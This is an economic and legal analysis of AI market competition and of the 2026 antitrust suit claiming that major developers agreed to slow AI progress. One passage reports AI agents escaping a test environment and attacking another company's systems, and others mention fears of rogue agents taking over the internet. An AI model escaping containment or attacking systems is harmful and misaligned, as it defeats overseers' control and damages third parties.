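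A shortage of computing capacity also makes safety restrictions harder to interpret. Tunguz attributes the limited access to Anthropic's newest model, which about 40 organizations had at the time, to both capacity and security. A developer that can't serve everyone anyway may lose very little by restricting the model that needs the most computing power. A better test of such a restriction is whether the developer keeps it after getting new chips.

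### Whether buyers pay for safety

The earlier analysis of safer products assumed that buyers can recognize safety and will pay for it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly for AI models. A proper test might offer businesses a choice between models that differ only in price and accident rate. There also seems to be no published research showing whether customers left developers after the security incidents of 2026, or how much procurement rules add to the price of a safer model.

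The indirect evidence is mixed. The OECD warns that cybersecurity, safety and operational risks could increasingly hinder adoption. Buyers deterred by a danger to themselves would presumably pay something to remove it. But if they doubt all models equally, one developer's improvement may not win it many customers. The OECD adds that these concerns could favor large companies that bundle AI with security products.

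*State of AI* finds that users accept higher prices for a model that is much better or has a "trust advantage." Trust could equally mean confidence that a model won't delete files or that it will write working code. Safety may likewise explain part of the premium users pay for closed models, but brand reputation, privacy and customer support could explain all of it.

Buyers may also respond to a company's conduct. Dawn.fi's *Anthropic tiukentaa Clauden käyttörajoituksia kasvavan kysynnän vuoksi* (2026), a Finnish news report, says that Anthropic won users from OpenAI after it refused to work with the Pentagon. It gives no figures, and Anthropic had greatly improved its coding tool a few months earlier, which may also have attracted users. Customers who approved of the refusal were rewarding a political or ethical stance rather than paying for a product with fewer accidents.

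Buyers often can't judge what they are getting. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, note that consumers cannot easily predict how often an AI product will invent facts. They cite DoNotPay, which called its service the "world's first robot lawyer" and faced a US Federal Trade Commission complaint for deceptive claims. Rare but serious accidents are even harder to anticipate, because most customers have never experienced one.

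Researchers could learn more from existing data. OpenRouter records how long different hosts of the same open model keep customers' data, so researchers could estimate how much buyers pay for privacy when the model is the same. Adding safety test results to Demirer and colleagues' analysis of prices would be less convincing but still useful. Without such work, it remains unclear whether developers can recover the cost of safety from their customers.

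### Developers and the firms that build on them

Many people buy AI from a firm that has adapted a developer's model. Qian and colleagues study one developer that sells to two such firms, for example two makers of legal assistants. The developer first sets one price for fine-tuning (training its model further on a firm's own data) and another for each use. The firms then decide how much data to use, and finally set prices for their customers.

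Firm 1's sales are:

d1 = 1 − p1 − a(p1 − p2) + z1 + b(z1 − z2)

Here p is a product's price and z is its quality. The number a measures how readily customers switch to the cheaper product, and b measures how readily they switch to the higher-quality one. A rule that makes prices easier to compare raises a, and a rule that makes quality easier to compare raises b.

In a model by Qian and colleagues, fine-tuning on x units of data raises quality by x and costs the developer cx² in computing and the firm ex² in data preparation. They prove that stronger price competition reduces consumer surplus if c + 2e is below a certain level and increases it otherwise. Stronger quality competition always increases consumer surplus.

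The table gives solutions to their model for two levels of cost. In the first pair of columns, c is 0.3 and e is 0.6. In the second pair, c is 0.6 and e is 1.2. The original model's quality is 0, b is 1, and price competition a rises from 1 to 1.5.

| | Lower costs, a = 1 | Lower costs, a = 1.5 | Higher costs, a = 1 | Higher costs, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality added by fine-tuning | 0.367 | 0.327 | 0.136 | 0.127 |
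| Price to customers | 0.797 | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.691 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.325 | 0.315 | 0.177 | 0.190 |

Stronger price competition lowers firms' margins, so each extra customer is worth less and firms spend less on quality to attract them. When fine-tuning is cheap, firms do a lot of it, and they cut back sharply as price competition strengthens. Quality then falls by 0.041 and the price by only 0.032, so customers lose. When fine-tuning is expensive, firms have little of it to cut, and customers gain from the lower price.

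Quality competition has the opposite effect on fine-tuning. At the higher costs, raising b from 1 to 1.5 while a stays at 1 increases consumer surplus by 12%. The price also falls slightly, because the developer charges the firms less for each use. Qian and colleagues find that stronger quality competition always raises the developer's profit and lowers the firms' profits. Firms that build on AI models therefore have a reason to resist rules that make quality easier to compare.

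If quality includes safety that customers care about, publishing comparable accident rates would raise b. Making only prices easier to compare could reduce firms' spending on safety, and this becomes more likely as computing gets cheaper and more markets move into the low-cost range.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the developer has no competitors. A real developer that raised its price per use would risk losing the firms to a rival or an open model. The model also assumes that the firms can buy as much use as their customers want. In March 2026, the coding tool Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas, so shortages at the developers may reach the businesses that depend on them.

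Some developers also compete with their own customers. Anthropic sells a coding tool and supplies models to companies that make similar tools. In 2026 it stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions, as PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* describes. This protected scarce capacity, but the makers of those tools may now have to pay by the token to compete with a product that Anthropic sells at a flat rate.

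### Classifying the market segments

The table gives the form of competition that best fits each segment in 2026. It includes chips and cloud computing because they determine how much developers can supply. The OECD describes chip supply as inelastic, meaning it responds little to higher prices.

| Segment | Form of competition | Certainty | What would change the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
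| Chips and cloud computing | Quantity competition, with capacity ordered well in advance | Fairly high | Idle data centers and falling rents |
| Newest closed models, sold by the token | Competition in quality at stable prices; close to quantity competition when computing power is short | Moderate | Frequent price cuts, or evidence of ample spare capacity |
| Subscriptions for chat and coding | Competition over the use included at a fixed price; close to quantity competition when limits bind | Moderate | Limits that few subscribers reach, or clear prices per unit |
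| Mid-range closed models | Price competition, partly with open models | Moderate | Higher switching costs, or a wider gap in ability between closed and open models |
| Open models with many hosts | Price competition | High | A chip shortage that prevents hosts from taking on customers |
| Models restricted to selected customers | Neither basic model fits, because the developer chooses its buyers | Low | General release, or a comparable model from a rival |
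| Products built on developers' models | Competition in both price and quality | Low, because the evidence is mostly theoretical | Binding quotas from developers, or developers taking over the market with their own products |

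## The 2026 antitrust dispute over slowing AI development

AI subscribers usually pay a fixed monthly price, so what they get for their money depends on how quickly developers improve their products. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow those improvements. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers ask a federal court to treat a proposed safety commitment as an illegal agreement between competitors.

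### From the July statement to the lawsuit

In July, leaders and employees of AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began then. That month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

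Amodei cited the attack in his essay of September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also argued that AI was speeding up its own development and leaving safety research behind. Holland & Knight summarizes the three steps he proposed:

1. Developers give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
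2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. A model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate, for example, would have to pass alignment tests before its developer went further. The limits could also cover training compute and the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Coordination extends to nondemocratic governments, with inspections to verify compliance.

In the second step, competitors would agree on how they develop their products. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei saw the legal difficulty and asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption.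 The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reports.

The plaintiffs filed their case on September 18 in the Northern District of California. They seek triple damages for individuals who bought subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini from September 12 onward. According to Arab48's Arabic-language report *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they also want an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates, which would leave each company free to slow down by itself.

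SpaceXAI then tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse. On November 16, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California had denied SpaceXAI's request in what appears to be the same case. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

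### Whether the companies agreed

US courts do not treat similar behavior by competitors as proof of an agreement, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers may both pause simply because each fears a disaster. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that the companies committed to one another.

Their evidence is executives' public statements and press reports. Stan quotes them describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

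It is less clear what the rivals accepted. A company can say that the industry should slow down without promising to cap training compute or postpone a model. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption was about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which could mean outside evaluations, a slower pace or both. Lehane's confirmation seems stronger evidence because it describes contact between competitors, but they may have discussed only safety methods.

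The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' requests for a waiver show they knew the risk and went ahead anyway. The requests are weak evidence of motive, since companies that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also ask whether they could lawfully coordinate. If courts treated such questions as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to stop asking them in public.

### How courts judge agreements between competitors

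If there was an agreement, its legality may depend on whether the court applies the per se rule and condemns it outright, or applies the rule of reason and weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

Agreements to restrict output normally fall under the per se rule. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such agreements are very likely to harm competition. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, which concerned televised college football, because teams can't offer a league without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would find it hard to make the same argument, since each already sells its models without the others' help.

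An agreement to slow AI development may still be unlawful under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by members, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

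The engineers argued that price competition could harm third parties. A client who hires the cheapest engineer saves money, while the people who later drive over the bridge bear much of the risk. The argument wasn't absurd, but the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that judges could not reopen the choice for one industry. The Buist plaintiffs reason much as the Court did. According to CBS News, they argue that competing AI developers may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous."

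The distinction between buyers and third parties is even clearer in a later case, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city was the buyer, and the people they defended were the third parties. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the higher fees had improved legal representation, but still found the boycott illegal per se.

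Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a pause in AI development that evaluators monitor and that only a failed test can trigger, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the market. But no precedent he cites requires such leniency, and a company considering a pause would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether a court would agree.

### What slower progress costs subscribers

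The plaintiffs claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. In economic terms, they allege a restriction on quality. In the earlier release example, the new model is worth 1 more per unit than the old one, and buyers lose 5.0 per period if its release is delayed. The companies would also raise the price by 0.4 if they released the model, so a delay means existing buyers lose only 0.6 on each of the 8 units they already buy.

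But AI developers often introduce better models at nearly the same price. Subscribers who would have received the new model without paying more lose the full 1 per unit when its release is delayed. The plaintiffs' theory therefore fits the way developers sell subscriptions better than it fits the basic model.

Proving the size of the loss will be harder. It should be measured against the speed each company would have chosen alone, not the fastest speed possible. OpenAI paused some training in August because of its own security problems, and subscribers couldn't recover damages from its rivals for a delay OpenAI would have chosen anyway. An agreement made in September would also have had little effect on the models on sale that month, because developers had already trained them.

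The plaintiffs do not claim that the danger is fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control safety. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs consider Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability."

That argument depends on the assumption that a company will restrain itself if it has to pay for the damage it causes. The release example based on Choi and colleagues offers some support for this assumption. In the example, two developers race to release a risky product when each pays 1 for an accident. If the payment rises to about 1.26, each prefers to wait whatever its rival does. An accident that costs society 2 would justify this payment, and the developers would not need an agreement to wait.

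The plaintiffs' alternative, higher liability, works only if a company can pay. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer's total assets, and liability beyond those assets adds no deterrence. Higher liability therefore works best for accidents that would hurt a developer without bankrupting it. Amodei mainly fears something worse, such as swarms of rogue agents taking over the internet.

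### Benefits that buyers would share

Defenders of a slowdown could argue that it protects long-run output, because a catastrophe might destroy the market. This argument presents a public benefit as one that can count under a consumer-welfare test.

Suppose a catastrophe would permanently end AI sales. In the release example, buyers receive a surplus of 29.0 a month from the new model once the one-month delay ends. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, that stream is worth about 552 today. A delay that costs buyers 5.0 therefore benefits them if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.9 percentage points.

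A court might doubt any estimate of such a probability, because it would have to come from expert judgment and not from a record of past catastrophes. The argument is also based on the wrong losses, since it includes the AI services that buyers would lose after a catastrophe but not the deaths of people who never bought any. And it doesn't apply to dangers that leave the market intact, such as attackers using AI to shut down hospitals while AI sales continue to grow.

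A delay may also benefit buyers by giving the developer time to make the new model safer for them. If the developer sells the model for six months after the delay, the extra safety must be worth at least 0.19 per unit to compensate buyers for waiting, or about a fifth of what the model's greater capability is worth to them. The evidence on AI purchases discussed earlier does not settle whether buyers value safety this much.

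When customers want safety, it is part of a product's quality, and companies can collude by limiting it. If developers agreed not to deploy a safeguard that customers wanted, they would be fixing quality, as the European carmakers did when they limited exhaust cleaning. An agreement to postpone a more capable model also restricts quality, but unlike an agreement against safeguards, it might improve safety.

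Even this defense has a problem in American law. The engineers also claimed that their restriction improved what clients received. A court could accept that a safer model benefits its buyers and still reject the premise that developers need relief from competition to provide one.

### Harm to people outside the market

A consumer-welfare test compares what buyers pay and receive with and without the agreement. In the running example, a joint cap at the cartel output therefore fails the test whether external harm is 2 per unit, in which case the cap lowers social welfare, or 6 per unit, in which case the cap raises social welfare.

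There are sensible reasons to keep the test narrow. Antitrust judges know more about prices and market shares than about the chance of a cyberattack, and companies can invent a public benefit for almost any restriction. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to its panel in November, one contributor objected that counting safety would encourage courts to weigh many other social goals against competition, and thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might rule out such balancing.

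Leaving external harm to other laws makes sense if those laws control it. A regulator could restrict dangerous models while antitrust law kept their sellers competing. If no regulator does this, the consumer-welfare test can block the only restraint available, even if it does more good than harm.

European law gives companies more room to defend an agreement. Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can exempt any type of agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable to achieving it, and the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

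The European Commission has sometimes counted benefits to the wider public. In a decision published in 2000, it allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. It found that the environmental benefits were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, and that buyers would also recover this cost through lower electricity bills.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more cautious. They allow companies to count collective benefits, such as cleaner air, only if the buyers in the market substantially overlap with the people who benefit. Those buyers' share of the benefit must also be large enough to compensate them for the restriction.

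The European exemption's requirement that buyers be no worse off can call for a much larger reduction in harm than is needed to raise social welfare. When two firms that compete on quantity cut output to the cartel level, buyers lose 5.5 for each unit removed, while society gains if the external harm per unit exceeds 4.5. If each unit of AI causes 6 in harm, buyers break even only if they bear 92% of that harm themselves. If they bear half, the harm must reach 11 per unit for them to break even. The exemption would therefore be most useful against dangers that threaten nearly everyone, provided that a large part of the public also buys AI.

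A joint pause would also have trouble meeting the other conditions. The companies would have to show that outside evaluators or stronger safeguards couldn't achieve the same result. If every leading developer joined, they might eliminate competition over new capabilities, even though open models would still compete for older work.

### Why an effective pause resembles a cartel

Felstead applies the American rules to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under this scheme, evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. They resume after the original developer has investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

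The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is small because there is no agreement. If they sign a formal agreement, a court may treat it as a plain restriction on output. An intermediate option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

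Felstead mainly argues that what makes a pause effective also helps to prove an agreement. For a pause to work, developers have to commit to it, notify one another, allow verification and penalize anyone who defects. In the model of repeated competition, firms keep to a restriction only if they expect to be caught and punished for breaking it. A plaintiff who found the rules for detecting and punishing defection would have most of the evidence needed to prove a cartel.

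Removing those features lowers the legal risk but makes the pause less likely to last. Felstead recalls that a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

The distinction between a promise and an agreement doesn't always match the effect on buyers. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but the other project would have to accept its help, which could create an agreement.

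Yet the lawful half of this promise, a company's unilateral decision to stop competing, could hurt buyers as much. If one of the two firms in the running example stopped selling, buyers would lose about half their surplus. Antitrust law focuses on agreements partly because courts can't sensibly order a company to keep competing.

### The "moat-digging" objection

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He questioned why companies wanted both more safety rules for the industry and permission to agree on limits.

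The economic concern is that the two measures could reinforce each other, because regulation can make an otherwise unprofitable agreement profitable. In the earlier market with five identical firms that compete on quantity, three firms that restrict output together earn 3 each instead of 4, because the other two expand. If regulation prevents those two from selling more than their original 2 units each, the three firms can cut their combined output from 6 to 4 and earn 5.33 each, while consumer surplus falls from 50 to 32.

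Ferguson identifies a way for the companies to profit from the rules but doesn't show that they want the rules for that reason. Companies that worried about harm moving to outsiders would want the same restrictions.

The request for regulation itself raises few antitrust problems, because American courts generally protect lobbying, even by companies that hope to weaken their competitors. The Buist plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

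Asking for binding rules is also in some tension with asking for an exemption. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, so they would hardly need an exemption to comply. An exemption matters mainly if companies want to set the limits themselves or coordinate before Congress acts.

### Safety work that existing law allows

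Current and former officials have generally resisted a special exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, says that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, has invited developers to bring their concerns to it. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analysis, reports both positions.

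They are right about much of the work developers might want to do together. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers could similarly exchange reports of misuse or methods for detecting it, without discussing prices, output or strategy. In the earlier model of safety research, buyers gain from such sharing because one firm's discoveries improve both products. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only those already available to the public.

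Kanter goes further and argues that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That is plausible for safety that customers can recognize and will pay for, but less convincing for harm to others, because a developer that protects bystanders at its own expense may lose sales to a careless rival. Existing law may leave enough room for safety research while still preventing developers from agreeing to hold back the product.

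### Proposals for safe harbors

In a March article, Felstead proposes several ways to give companies more certainty. One is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which places qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions to address specific safety risks, subject to time limits and review.

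The limit on damages could matter as much as the legal test. In the release example, a joint delay raises the two firms' profits by 1.28 and costs existing buyers 4.8. With triple damages of 14.4, a chance of losing in court above about 9% would wipe out the firms' expected gain. With single damages of 4.8, that threshold would be about 27%. Neither threshold depends on how much external harm the delay prevents, so heavy damages deter useful delays as well as harmful ones. A profit-seeking cartel would also benefit from lower damages, which is why Felstead attaches conditions.

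Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would protect research and warnings about dangerous models, but not necessarily a decision to delay releases.

The antitrust agencies could act sooner by issuing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, with Ferguson dissenting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. In November, the Chamber's contributors on AI safety were still discussing guidance as a possibility. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, and one suggested leaving safety to a standards organization.

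A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched the program on July 8 and withdrew a 1987 letter less than a month later (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A developer planning a long pause would therefore have to consider whether the department might later reverse its position.

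Private plaintiffs could also sue despite a favorable letter. Guidance controls only how the agencies use their discretion, though a court may find it persuasive. The plaintiffs in the Buist case sued without waiting for an agency to act. Felstead notes that state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy either.

A binding requirement would offer firmer protection, but Felstead sees no sign that Congress will soon adopt one. President Trump has dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Some nonprofits are seeking a requirement through the courts instead. In November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in California state court to freeze development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, the companies could slow down under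 a court order without having to agree among themselves.
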